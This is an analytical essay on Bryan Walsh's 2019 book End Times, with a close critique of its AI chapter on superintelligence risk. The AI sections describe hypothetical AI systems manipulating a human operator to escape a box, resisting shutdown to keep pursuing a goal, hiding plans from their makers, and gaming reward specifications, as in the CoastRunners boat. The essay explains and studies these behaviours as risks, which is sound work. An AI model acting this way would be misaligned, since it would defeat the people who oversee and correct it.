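# Bryan Walsh's End Times (2019) and its chapter on artificial intelligence

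## The author, the idea of existential risk and the eight threats in the book

*End Times: A Brief Guide to the End of the World* is a non-fiction book by the American journalist Bryan Walsh about how humanity could die out. Hachette Books published it on 27 August 2019. Its 416 pages cover eight threats: asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, infectious disease, biotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI) and extraterrestrials. Walsh then asks how the survivors of a global catastrophe might feed themselves. Much of the book is reportage, in which he visits or interviews people who work on each danger. He argues that governments could do far more about most of these threats.

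Walsh took a degree in English at Princeton and, according to the podcast OnePitch (2021), started at *Time* magazine in 2001. He stayed for more than 15 years, covering SARS from Hong Kong and avian flu in Southeast Asia. A staff biography, Time's *Bryan Walsh*, lists his later posts as Tokyo bureau chief in 2006 and 2007, energy and environment correspondent, and international editor. In International Policy Digest's *Q&A with 'End Times' Author Bryan Walsh*, he said that covering epidemics and climate change led him directly to the subject of global catastrophe. When the book came out, he had left *Time* and was editing OneZero, a science and technology publication on Medium that he had helped to launch. He joined the news site Axios in February 2020.

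### What extinction would cost

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects, for example through a collapse from which the survivors never recover. Walsh sometimes uses the term more loosely. His opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune, *A giant volcano could end human life on Earth* (2019), extends it to "global devastation", and some of the book's eight threats qualify only in that wider sense.

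Three more terms are useful for understanding the AI chapter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its makers or users want. Walsh thinks AGI may be impossible to build, but would be extremely dangerous if it is possible.

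Walsh opens the book with an argument from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit thought the moral gap between the two wars was very much larger than the gap between peace and the first war, though he guessed that most people would think the reverse. Killing the last one percent would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Walsh says that roughly 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019 and that tens or hundreds of billions could live later if humanity does not go extinct.

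The argument depends on counting people who do not exist yet, so it will not persuade someone who thinks only living people can have a claim on us. Walsh offers that reader a second argument, taken from the New York University ethicist Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler holds that much of what we do now gets its value from a future we will never see. Searching for a cancer cure, for example, would lose most of its point if humanity were going to die out in thirty years. On this view, extinction would damage the lives of people living today.

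Mainstream economics, by contrast, gives the distant future little weight. Economists apply a social discount rate, which reduces a future gain or loss by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 5 percent, a loss 500 years away is divided by 1.05 to the power of 500, or about 39 billion. Walsh (2019), in *Why Your Brain Can't Process Climate Change*, an extract from the book published in *Time*, writes that it would be worth spending only about $2,200 today to prevent damage of $87 trillion, the size of the world economy in 2019, in 500 years, and only 13 cents if the damage were 700 years away. Walsh accepts discounting for a business loan but finds the results confounding over centuries. He also points out that the rate includes an ethical choice about how much the future counts.

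Walsh's other explanation for neglect is psychological. People have never lived through an extinction, so they treat "very unlikely" as "zero". In the volcano piece, he shows why that mistake matters. If an eruption of the largest class kills 10 percent of humanity and occurs once every 714,000 years, the rarest estimate he gives, the average toll is over 1,000 deaths a year. At one eruption every 45,000 years, his most frequent estimate in that piece, the toll is about 17,000 a year. Aviation accidents killed 556 people worldwide in 2018, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration spends more than $7 billion a year on air safety, compared with about $22 million for the country's volcano hazard programmes. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it should persuade even a reader who rejects Parfit.

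### The research groups

Walsh could write the book as a single survey because a small field had already begun to study these dangers together. Its best-known centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to work on what he called big-picture questions for humanity. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroids, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology together, much as Walsh later did for general readers. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house in the institute's early days. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and, in its closing statement, blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty.

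The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Arc, he at first hoped to bring on the "singularity", the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. He then decided that a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone, and turned to preventing that.

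Walsh quotes people from the remaining groups in the book. Seth Baum speaks for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank founded in 2011 that studies the largest risks and ways to reduce them. The physicist Max Tegmark belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which aims to steer powerful technologies away from disaster; The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon* dates the institute's opening in Boston to May 2014. Allison Duettmann works on AI safety at the Foresight Institute, which started in 1986 as a promoter of nanotechnology.

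These groups are less independent of one another than the list suggests. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have written together. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told The New Republic in 2014 that he had given a couple of million dollars to eight organisations in and around the field. When several of Walsh's experts agree, especially about AI, their agreement comes partly from one circle of colleagues and donors.

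### Seven threats and what to do about them

Walsh starts with asteroids because they are his hopeful case. He spent a night with the Catalina Sky Survey on Mount Lemmon, outside Tucson, Arizona, where astronomers watch screens for rocks that might cross Earth's path. NASA began the systematic search, called Spaceguard, in the 1990s. By 2019 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre. Asteroids are the one threat on the list that people can truly predict, because astronomers can calculate their orbits far in advance. Walsh compares a collision to two cars merging on a highway, where one has to give way. Earth is too big to slow down, but a laser, a spacecraft that rams the asteroid or a nuclear explosion could change the asteroid's speed. He wants countries with space programmes to pay for more of this work and to practise it. Science News'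 *'End Times' explores the catastrophic events that could kill us all* mentioned a first rehearsal, which NASA had planned for 2022.

NASA rehearsed deflecting an asteroid on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a rock about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The test supports Walsh's optimism about small asteroids. But an asteroid four kilometres across, about as long as Central Park, has some 15,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same blow would barely change its course. Deflecting an asteroid that size would take decades of warning or a much harder push.

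A supervolcano can produce an eruption that scores 8, the maximum, on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. About 20 exist, one of them under Yellowstone National Park. Lava and hot ash would devastate the region, and people worldwide would die afterwards as sulphur in the upper atmosphere dimmed the sun, temperatures dropped and harvests failed. Nobody can stop such an eruption today. Walsh mentions one scheme to drill nearly 10 kilometres down and cool the magma with water, at a cost of around $3.5 billion. Indiana Public Media adds that the cooling would take thousands of years and that many volcanologists doubt it would work. Walsh's practical proposal is to spend about $370 million a year to give the rest of the world volcano monitoring as good as that of the United States. A few months' notice would allow governments to evacuate people and store food.

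Walsh dates humanity's power to destroy itself to 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. Open Letters Review's *End Times by Bryan Walsh* quotes at length his account of the first fractions of a second of a nuclear explosion. He is most afraid of a war that nobody intends. Computer errors nearly set off a nuclear exchange more than once during the Cold War, and one government can misread another's move. When he spoke to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the United States had just left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and both countries were modernising their arsenals. Walsh sees no defence against the missiles themselves, so the only protections left are care in a crisis and agreements to cut the number of missiles.

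Of the eight threats, Walsh knew climate change best, having followed it through years of United Nations conferences, including Copenhagen. He thinks warming is unlikely to become an existential threat, because governments would have to do almost nothing about emissions and the climate would have to respond at the extreme end of the range. He worries more that a hotter world would make pandemics and wars more likely. He favours machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air because, he argues, they would bring the benefit at once, whereas cutting emissions asks people to make sacrifices now for a later benefit, which they are bad at doing. In KPBS's *Book By Science Journalist Details Ways Planet Can Be Wiped Out* (2019), he calls for a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to make carbon removal affordable.

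Walsh doubts that a natural germ could wipe out humanity, although infectious disease has killed more people than any war or natural disaster and he had seen new outbreaks first-hand. Ebola kills a large share of its victims but spreads with difficulty, while measles spreads easily but rarely kills. He attributes this trade-off to evolution, since a germ that kills every host cannot keep spreading. Smallpox was an exception, both contagious and deadly, and Walsh names it as a possible worst nightmare. Vaccines and antibiotics have cut the toll of many diseases, but air travel lets a new one reach any city within a day or so. The COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after the book was published.

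Biotechnology worries Walsh more because it could remove the natural limit. With gene editing and synthetic biology, which means designing living things much as programmers write code, someone could build a virus that is both highly contagious and highly lethal. Walsh compares this trend with computing, where only institutions could run a computer in the 1960s but now anyone can, and some people write malware. If biology follows the same path, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe will keep growing, and a single terrorist or careless laboratory could be enough. He points out that some scientists already enhance viruses to study them, and that the US military's leading infectious disease laboratory had to shut in the summer of 2019 over safety concerns. He reports that biologists are trying to write safety rules for the new tools, which is a modest remedy by comparison.

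The alien chapter is the most speculative. A hostile species able to travel between stars would defeat us at once, so Walsh offers no defence. He is more interested in why we have found no sign of other civilisations. The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked over lunch where everybody was, given how many stars the galaxy holds. (Walsh sets the lunch in Princeton, but it took place at Los Alamos.) One possible answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves once their technology becomes powerful enough. If astronomers ever found the ruins of one, Walsh would take it as a warning about our own chances.

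### How Walsh ranks the dangers

In the Princeton interview, Walsh says that asteroids worry him least and that supervolcanoes are the largest natural risk. He says nuclear war would be the probable cause if the world ended that day, but he puts biotechnology first for the years ahead. Big Think's author page, *Bryan Walsh*, seems to contradict this ranking, because there he calls supervolcanoes the "single, biggest threat to the human race". In the transcript of the video, *Yellowstone's supervolcano*, however, he calls them the "single biggest natural threat", and the summary on the author page left out "natural".

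Walsh orders the two natural threats by frequency. Science News puts the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid the length of Central Park at 0.000005 percent, which is 0.0005 percent per century, or 5 in a million. Walsh told Princeton Alumni Weekly that a supereruption happens every 20,000 to 30,000 years, which makes the chance per century about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. His volcano piece gives much longer intervals.

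| Event | Frequency as stated | Chance per century | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid as long as Central Park | 0.000005 percent a year | 0.0005 percent | Science News |
| Supereruption anywhere | once in 20,000 to 30,000 years | 0.33 to 0.5 percent | Princeton Alumni Weekly |
| Supereruption anywhere | once in 45,000 to 714,000 years | 0.014 to 0.22 percent | The Salt Lake Tribune |
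| Supereruption at Yellowstone | 1 in 730,000 a year | 0.014 percent | The Salt Lake Tribune |

On the Princeton figures, a supereruption is roughly 700 to 1,000 times as likely as the impact, and even the lowest estimate of eruption frequency makes it almost 30 times as likely. But these ratios compare an eruption that people would probably survive with an impact that they might well not survive. Indiana Public Media reports that when NASA scientists compared eruptions with impacts of similar destructive power, they found the eruptions only about twice as frequent. This still supports Walsh's ordering of the two, but by a much smaller margin than the raw frequencies suggest.

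Walsh uses Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, to argue that a supereruption could bring humanity close to extinction. Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago and, by some estimates he cites, left as few as 4,000 people alive. Mike Poland, the geophysicist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, disagrees in *No, Yellowstone isn't going to wipe out humanity* (2019). He accepts that genetic evidence points to a population of a few thousand around that time, at least among the people who left Africa, but doubts that Toba was the cause. Archaeologists in India have found much the same human activity below and above Toba's ash layer, lake sediments in East Africa show no environmental catastrophe, and people in southern Africa were thriving. Humans also survived the eruption of Taupo in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago, and both eruptions were larger than Yellowstone's last big one.

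Humans have survived twice, which makes extinction unlikely but does not prove it impossible, so Poland's flat "no" goes a little further than his evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtime member of FHI, also gives a low estimate, putting the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020). Even if volcanoes accounted for all of that risk and supereruptions were as frequent as Walsh said in Princeton, only 2 or 3 in a hundred would end civilisation for good. Walsh's own figure of 10 percent killed would leave nearly seven billion people alive, most of them in urgent need of food.

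### Living through it

The survival chapter is mainly about food. A large asteroid, a supereruption and a nuclear war would all darken the sky with soot, dust or sulphur. For nuclear war, Walsh draws on 1983 research by the astronomer Carl Sagan and others, in which thousands of warheads cut sunlight by more than 90 percent. Private bunkers and stockpiles would not last through several years of darkness. Storing enough food for everybody is also hopeless, because Walsh says the pile would reach to the moon and back 40 times.

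So Walsh looks for food that grows in the dark. His guide is David Denkenberger, an engineer and co-author of *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), who had read a paper suggesting that fungi flourished after an earlier mass extinction and might dominate the world again once humans had gone. Denkenberger asked why people shouldn't eat the mushrooms and survive. A long winter would kill trillions of trees, and fungi can digest wood. Rats can live on what the fungi leave, and they breed so quickly that, by Denkenberger's calculation, all of humanity could be eating them within two years. Beetles also feed on dead wood, and ground-up leaves make a tea with vitamin C. Walsh tried cricket meatballs and fried mealworms at an insect food fair in Richmond, Virginia, and found them passable.

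Business Insider's *In the event of a killer asteroid, volcanic apocalypse, or nuclear holocaust* (2019) gives Walsh's estimate that a log three feet long and four inches thick produces 2.2 pounds of mushrooms in four years. Fresh mushrooms contain so few calories that one adult living on them alone would need about ten thousand such logs. Growing mushrooms this way could supplement a diet or, with more efficient methods, feed a small surviving population, but it would take a lot of organised labour. Walsh expects people to provide that labour, because in past disasters they have mostly helped each other.

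For the worst cases, Walsh describes refuges that people would enter before anything goes wrong. A draft might pick 5,000 people with varied skills and send them underground for a year, so that someone could restart civilisation if everyone above ground died. He admits that this sounds insane and that volunteers might be scarce. He defends it on Parfit's grounds, since a few thousand survivors would be enough to keep all later generations possible.

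The same reasoning could justify a colony on Mars, and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos both present space settlement as protection for the species. Walsh agrees that humanity should eventually expand beyond Earth, and he borrows Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss if it never does. But he thinks Mars would make a poor refuge. The air is unbreathable, the cold is severe, and the round trip alone would expose astronauts to as much as two-thirds of the advised radiation limit. Earth would be easier to live on even after a nuclear war. He would rather spend the money on preventing the catastrophes and preparing people here to survive one.

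## What the AI chapter argues and where its ideas came from

Walsh's AI chapter relies on an argument that other people had already worked out, because nobody could show him a superintelligence the way astronomers could show him how they look for asteroids. The main steps appear in Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, a long extract that contains only part of the chapter. Most of the ideas come from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Walsh uses Bostrom's published work, especially the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the extract contains no interview with Bostrom or anyone else at FHI. He interviewed Seth Baum, whose line he introduces with "told me", and probably Allison Duettmann, though he writes only that she "said" hers. He seems to have relied on existing writing or public remarks for Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher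 at the AI company DeepMind.

### A machine that improves itself

Walsh begins with how a superintelligence might arise. He takes from Yudkowsky the idea of a seed AI, a hypothetical AI that can improve its own design, including its ability to make further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, when he called the first machine more intelligent than any human the last invention people would ever need to make (Walsh quotes this as "final invention"). If the improvements came quickly enough, the AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence before people could respond, which is called a fast takeoff. Walsh compares this to moving the nuclear standoff of 1983 back to 1945, when nobody had experience living with atomic weapons. He doubts that the world would have survived.

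He says that we have already achieved this kind of self-improvement in narrow AI, and gives DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as the example. The program started with only the rules of the board game Go and soon played better than any human. It learned by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting the numbers inside its neural network to predict good moves and likely winners more accurately. But DeepMind's engineers had written the learning procedure and chosen the network's structure, and neither changed during training, so the program got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs.

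Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had pointed out this confusion four years before Walsh's book. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he wrote that plenty of people were working on machine learning but almost nobody on recursive self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. He also expected human engineers to do most of the work to reach AGI, with self-improvement taking over around that point. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a version of the argument by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in which self-improvement starts once an AI is better than humans at designing AI. That condition is more specific than general intelligence, and AlphaGo Zero was nowhere near meeting it.

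Even a true seed AI would not have to take off quickly. If its first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will take less than two years in total. But if the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, the first six will take 63 years. Walsh doesn't give a reason to expect the first pattern. He says only that a fast takeoff would be the most dangerous way for superintelligence to arrive, which is true even if a fast takeoff is unlikely.

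### When it might happen

Walsh reports wide disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. Ray Kurzweil of Google predicted human-level AI by 2029 and something like superintelligence by 2045, while Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said 2047. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge put the singularity between 2005 and 2030. By contrast, Andrew Ng, the former head of AI at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

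Walsh then cites a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, which he describes slightly inaccurately. He says that they asked hundreds of AI experts for optimistic and pessimistic predictions about AGI, and that the median answers were 2022 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which the chance of such a machine existing would be 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

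The same person could give both 2022 and 2075, so the two years don't represent two camps. Walsh leaves out 2040, the year by which the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance the machine would exist. That makes the experts look vaguer than they were. His labels resemble those in Tim Urban's popular blog Wait But Why, which called the three years "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic" but also gave the probability for each.

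Walsh also leaves out two questions that matter more to his argument. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The four groups they invited gave very different answers.

| Group | Replies | Median years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years / 30 years afterwards | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
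|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10% / 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15% / 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5% / 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5% / 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10% / 75% | 18% |

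A takeoff too fast for people to respond to would have to happen within the two-year window, which the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance. The overall results also depend heavily on who answered. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they expected the machine sooner and feared it more than the most-cited researchers did. Muehlhauser therefore prefers the most-cited group's median of 2050. But only 29 of that group replied, so their answers are also weak evidence about the field. The medians also exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90 percent question.

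Walsh argues that if nobody knows when AGI will come, nobody can safely assume that it is far away. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later used Szilard as a similar example in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that even Szilard could not have predicted when the technology would arrive.

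Walsh also quotes Stephen Hawking, who asked whether we would just leave the lights on if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades. Hawking published that line with three co-authors. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, came up with it, and predicted that people would credit it to Hawking.

Walsh's doubts about whether AGI is possible are less careful. He says that we don't understand human consciousness and don't know why we are "intelligent and self-aware", as if a machine would need to be both. Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, warned against this assumption in a talk at Google. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) separates the ability to choose effective actions from the ability to have experiences, so a machine could plan well without feeling anything. The rest of Walsh's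 argument requires only planning, so our ignorance about consciousness gives us little reason to think we are safe.

### Why Walsh thinks a box would fail

The developers of a seed AI might keep it in a "box", cut off from the internet and able to reach the world only through a human operator. Walsh thinks the AI would persuade the operator to let it out. Following Bostrom, he says it would be smarter than us in the way that Einstein was smarter than a mouse. It would instantly find the operator's weak point, whether greed, fear or a taste for flattery, and nobody could stop it once it was online.

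"Instantly" is an overstatement because, as Muehlhauser points out, some knowledge comes only from trying things in the world and waiting for the result, however fast the AI thinks. An AI in a box would have to learn about its operator through conversation. But it could have many conversations and would need to succeed in only one, so Walsh's conclusion is plausible even if the AI can't read its operator instantly.

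Walsh then says that if humans got in the AI's way, it would try to remove us and would succeed, because intelligence is the ability to apply knowledge to reach an objective. This makes the AI's success true by definition. In *Superintelligence*, on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski says that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. I think the example works against Walsh's definition, but it is less reassuring about an AI with internet access, which could pay people to do things or take over machines.

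### The broom and the off switch

Walsh rejects the film scenario in which an AI turns on its makers out of hatred or ambition. In the Princeton interview he compares the danger to the way humans push gorillas towards extinction because we want their habitat, not because we dislike them. Similarly, an AI would resist being unplugged because it could not reach its goal once it stopped running.

Walsh uses *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as his illustration, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot stop it. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he got the comparison from Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser may well have used it, but MIRI's detailed version is in Soares's Google talk, and Walsh may have mixed up the institute's two directors. The comparison is older than MIRI, since Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, applied Goethe's poem about the apprentice to automatic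 machines in 1960. The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the story with Pandora, Faust and Frankenstein among the tales of doom that people have always liked to tell.

Soares's version has a mechanism that the fairy tale lacks. In the transcript he posted as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, Mickey gives the broom a score and a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. Say the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the cauldron is full, then

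expected score = 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*.

Even with this seemingly modest goal, whose score can never go above 1, a broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full can still raise *p* slightly by fetching another bucket in case of a leak. Flooding the room doesn't lower the score. The program resists being switched off for the same reason. If letting Mickey stop the broom would leave *p* at 0.9, and blocking him would keep it at 0.999, the program blocks him.

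Soares says that designers would have to do extra work to keep a capable AI from looking for ways to avoid shutdown. One idea is to make the AI score by being suspended once someone presses a suspend button. But the AI might meet the technical definition of "suspended" while a second program it had built carried on with the job. Another idea is to make the expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so that the AI has no reason to interfere with it. Soares reported that no proposal so far had met all of his requirements. His position is still less hopeless than Walsh's, because he does not conclude that nobody could ever switch off a capable AI, while Walsh treats resistance as a property of every AI with a goal.

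Walsh also assumes that every AI has a goal in this sense, calling AI an "optimization machine" in its "silicon soul". Most AI programs did not have one when Muehlhauser wrote in 2015. As far as he could tell, Apple's assistant Siri followed a long list of rules about how to respond. But he expected goals to become more important as AI became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation.

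### Badly worded wishes

Walsh says that if nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, people have to give it the right goal beforehand. He uses Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for meeting the letter of a goal in a way the person who set it did not want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and lost his food and his daughter. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. One told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the planet and everything alive on it into energy to power its computation. An AI in charge of a paper clip factory might turn the universe into paper clips.

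Bostrom classes only the first of these AI examples, the electrodes, as perverse instantiation. The mathematical problem and the paper clips are his examples of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI converts everything it can reach into equipment for its goal. Better wording of the goal might prevent the electrodes but would not easily prevent the paper clip problem. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make exactly a million paper clips could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it would keep building machinery to check, much as Soares's broom keeps fetching water.

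Russell gives a more general explanation, which Soares quotes. A system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values, because they don't affect what it is optimising. If people care about one of those other variables, the best solution by the system's measure may be terrible for them, as it was for Midas, whose wish for gold didn't account for his daughter.

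### What had already gone wrong

Walsh then looks for evidence in existing software. Krakovna had collected cases of specification gaming, in which real AI systems score well without doing the intended task. Her *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) limits the term to clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. The list drew on several earlier collections.

Walsh's boat race story appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an AI to play the game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the AI still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Walsh tells this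 accurately, except that he calls the targets gates.

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind (2020) explain why the points were a bad guide. Rewards given along the way can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives points for getting closer to the finish and takes them away for going back, so a full circle earns nothing. The boat's targets didn't work this way, because it could earn points from them on every lap.

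Walsh's second example is wrong. He says that AI players in the space game *Elite Dangerous* learned to make extraordinarily powerful weapons and used them to annihilate human players. He cites the headline of Kotaku's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016), adding the word "human" before "players". The first sentence of that article attributes the weapons to a bug. As PC Gamer also reported, the game's developer, Frontier, traced them to a networking problem that merged the statistics of different guns, not to anything the computer-controlled ships had learned. Mark Allen, a programmer on the game, explained that a weapon could point to another weapon's data, so that a slow, powerful gun might fire at the speed of a fast, weak one. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* had already made a similar mistake, describing the case as algorithms exploiting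 flaws in the game's rules.

The boat race shows that an AI can pursue a badly chosen score in a way its makers never expected. It is not evidence for the rest of the argument, because the AI had no model of what its makers wanted and did nothing to stop them from changing the score.

### Choosing the values and passing them on

Baum told Walsh that once AIs reach a certain capacity, the outcome will depend on them whatever we do, so we should either never give them that capacity or make sure they will do something good with it. Walsh pursues the second option. He says the AI's only goal should be human survival and flourishing, and quotes Tegmark's remark that this only requires us to "capture the meaning of life".

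Walsh uses self-driving cars to show how hard that is. He asks whether a car should swerve to save a pedestrian if this endangers the driver, and whether it matters if one is old and the other young. Philosophers have argued about such trolley problems for decades, and he doubts that programmers will settle them. He adds that the people choosing the answers are unrepresentative, since only 12 percent of AI engineers are women. That figure probably comes from a 2018 count by *Wired* and the company Element AI. According to deeplearning.ai's *AI's Gender Imbalance*, it describes contributors to three leading research conferences, not engineers in general. When Element AI looked at 21 conferences in 2019, the share was 18 percent, which still supports Walsh's point that the people deciding are unrepresentative.

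The trolley problem makes the task look harder than it has to be, because not every safe AI needs a complete theory of ethics. In the discussion under Soares's post, a commenter familiar with MIRI's thinking says that people there favoured building the least powerful system that could end the period of greatest danger, and having it do as little else as possible. On this view, researchers can partly solve alignment, for a system with particular abilities. They would still have to specify "as little else as possible", which Mickey failed to do.

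Duettmann also asks how we would communicate the right values, even if we knew them, to a system that shares no intuitions or history with us. Walsh offers Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as a possible answer. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Walsh compares such an AI to a best friend who understands the meaning behind our words.

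Yudkowsky's AI would have to combine everyone's wishes, while a best friend has only one person to understand. Someone would have to decide whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them, and what to do if they never agree. The proposal describes a goal for the AI but doesn't explain how to make a machine pursue it, which is what Duettmann was asking.

### Understanding without caring

Two of Walsh's claims seem to contradict each other. He says that a superintelligence would instantly decode human psychology and motivation, but later that we can't expect even a superintelligence to know what we mean, only what we say or program. If it understands us well enough to manipulate an operator, it surely understands that Midas did not want his daughter turned to gold. Pinker made a similar objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, arguing that intelligence includes grasping what a speaker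 intends.

Bostrom had answered this in *Superintelligence*. The AI might understand that we didn't mean the electrodes, but its goal would be to make us happy as the program defined happiness, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care what they meant only when that helped it achieve its goal, for example by helping it hide its plans until they could no longer stop it.

This reply preserves Walsh's conclusion but changes the problem he describes. The AI could learn our intuitions, but its makers would have to give it the goal of following them before it became clever enough to resist correction. Pinker's objection still partly applies to an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language, because its makers might be able to build its understanding of those instructions into its goal. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on the same possibility.

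Walsh ends the extract with a hope that he calls slim and possibly impossible. Given enough time, he says, one of the other threats will destroy us unless we become much wiser, but a safe superintelligence could protect us, and building one would prove that we had the wisdom to deserve it. He was gloomier in the interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, where he said that controlling a superintelligence was "almost out of the question" and that he hoped science was not as good as scientists thought.

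The two statements are compatible if "control" means restraining an AI that is already superintelligent, which the book also calls impossible. But in the interview, Walsh also said he didn't see how research on AI ethics could work. That leaves Baum's first option, never building a superintelligent AI, and Walsh saw nothing likely to make the competing companies and countries stop.

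## Reviews in 2019 and rereading during the 2020 pandemic

Most reviewers liked *End Times*. The most expert of them, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed it in *Science* on 19 September 2019 under the title "Preparing for the unthinkable" and called it "an excellent general-purpose introduction" in a crowded field. But Baum was also one of the book's sources. Walsh quotes him as an authority in the AI chapter, on whether to withhold power from AIs or make sure they would use it well.

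Calling the book an "introduction" is also a limited compliment. Baum (2022), in *Book Review*, praised *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the same subject, for its depth and scholarship, but complained that Ord concentrated on the most extreme catastrophes, trusted too much in civilisation's resilience and gave too little attention to managing the risks. Walsh covers many disasters short of extinction and spends a chapter on feeding the survivors, so he does fairly well by the standards Baum applied to Ord, though he treats the subject in less depth than Ord.

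### Praise and complaints

The two main American trade magazines for books disagreed about whether Walsh has any answers. An anonymous reviewer in Kirkus Reviews called *End Times* a "hopeful call to arms" and found Walsh "most compelling" on how people could survive a catastrophe. Another anonymous reviewer, in Publishers Weekly on 14 June 2019, found the book "well-intentioned but unsatisfying". This reviewer accepted that it works as an introduction and noted its detailed account of asteroid tracking, including the small asteroid that surprised NASA's watchers when it exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. But the reviewer thought Walsh offered "very few clear answers", only a vague hope that people would find some.

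Kyle Plantz's review in Science News was closer to Kirkus's. He thought the plans for countering each threat set End Times apart from other doomsday books. He doubted that anyone could cool a supervolcano's magma, but agreed with Walsh that such schemes make people think beyond a human lifetime and might lead to more feasible ones. He also enjoyed the jokes, such as Walsh's remark that it might take the end of the world to make him eat a battered tarantula.

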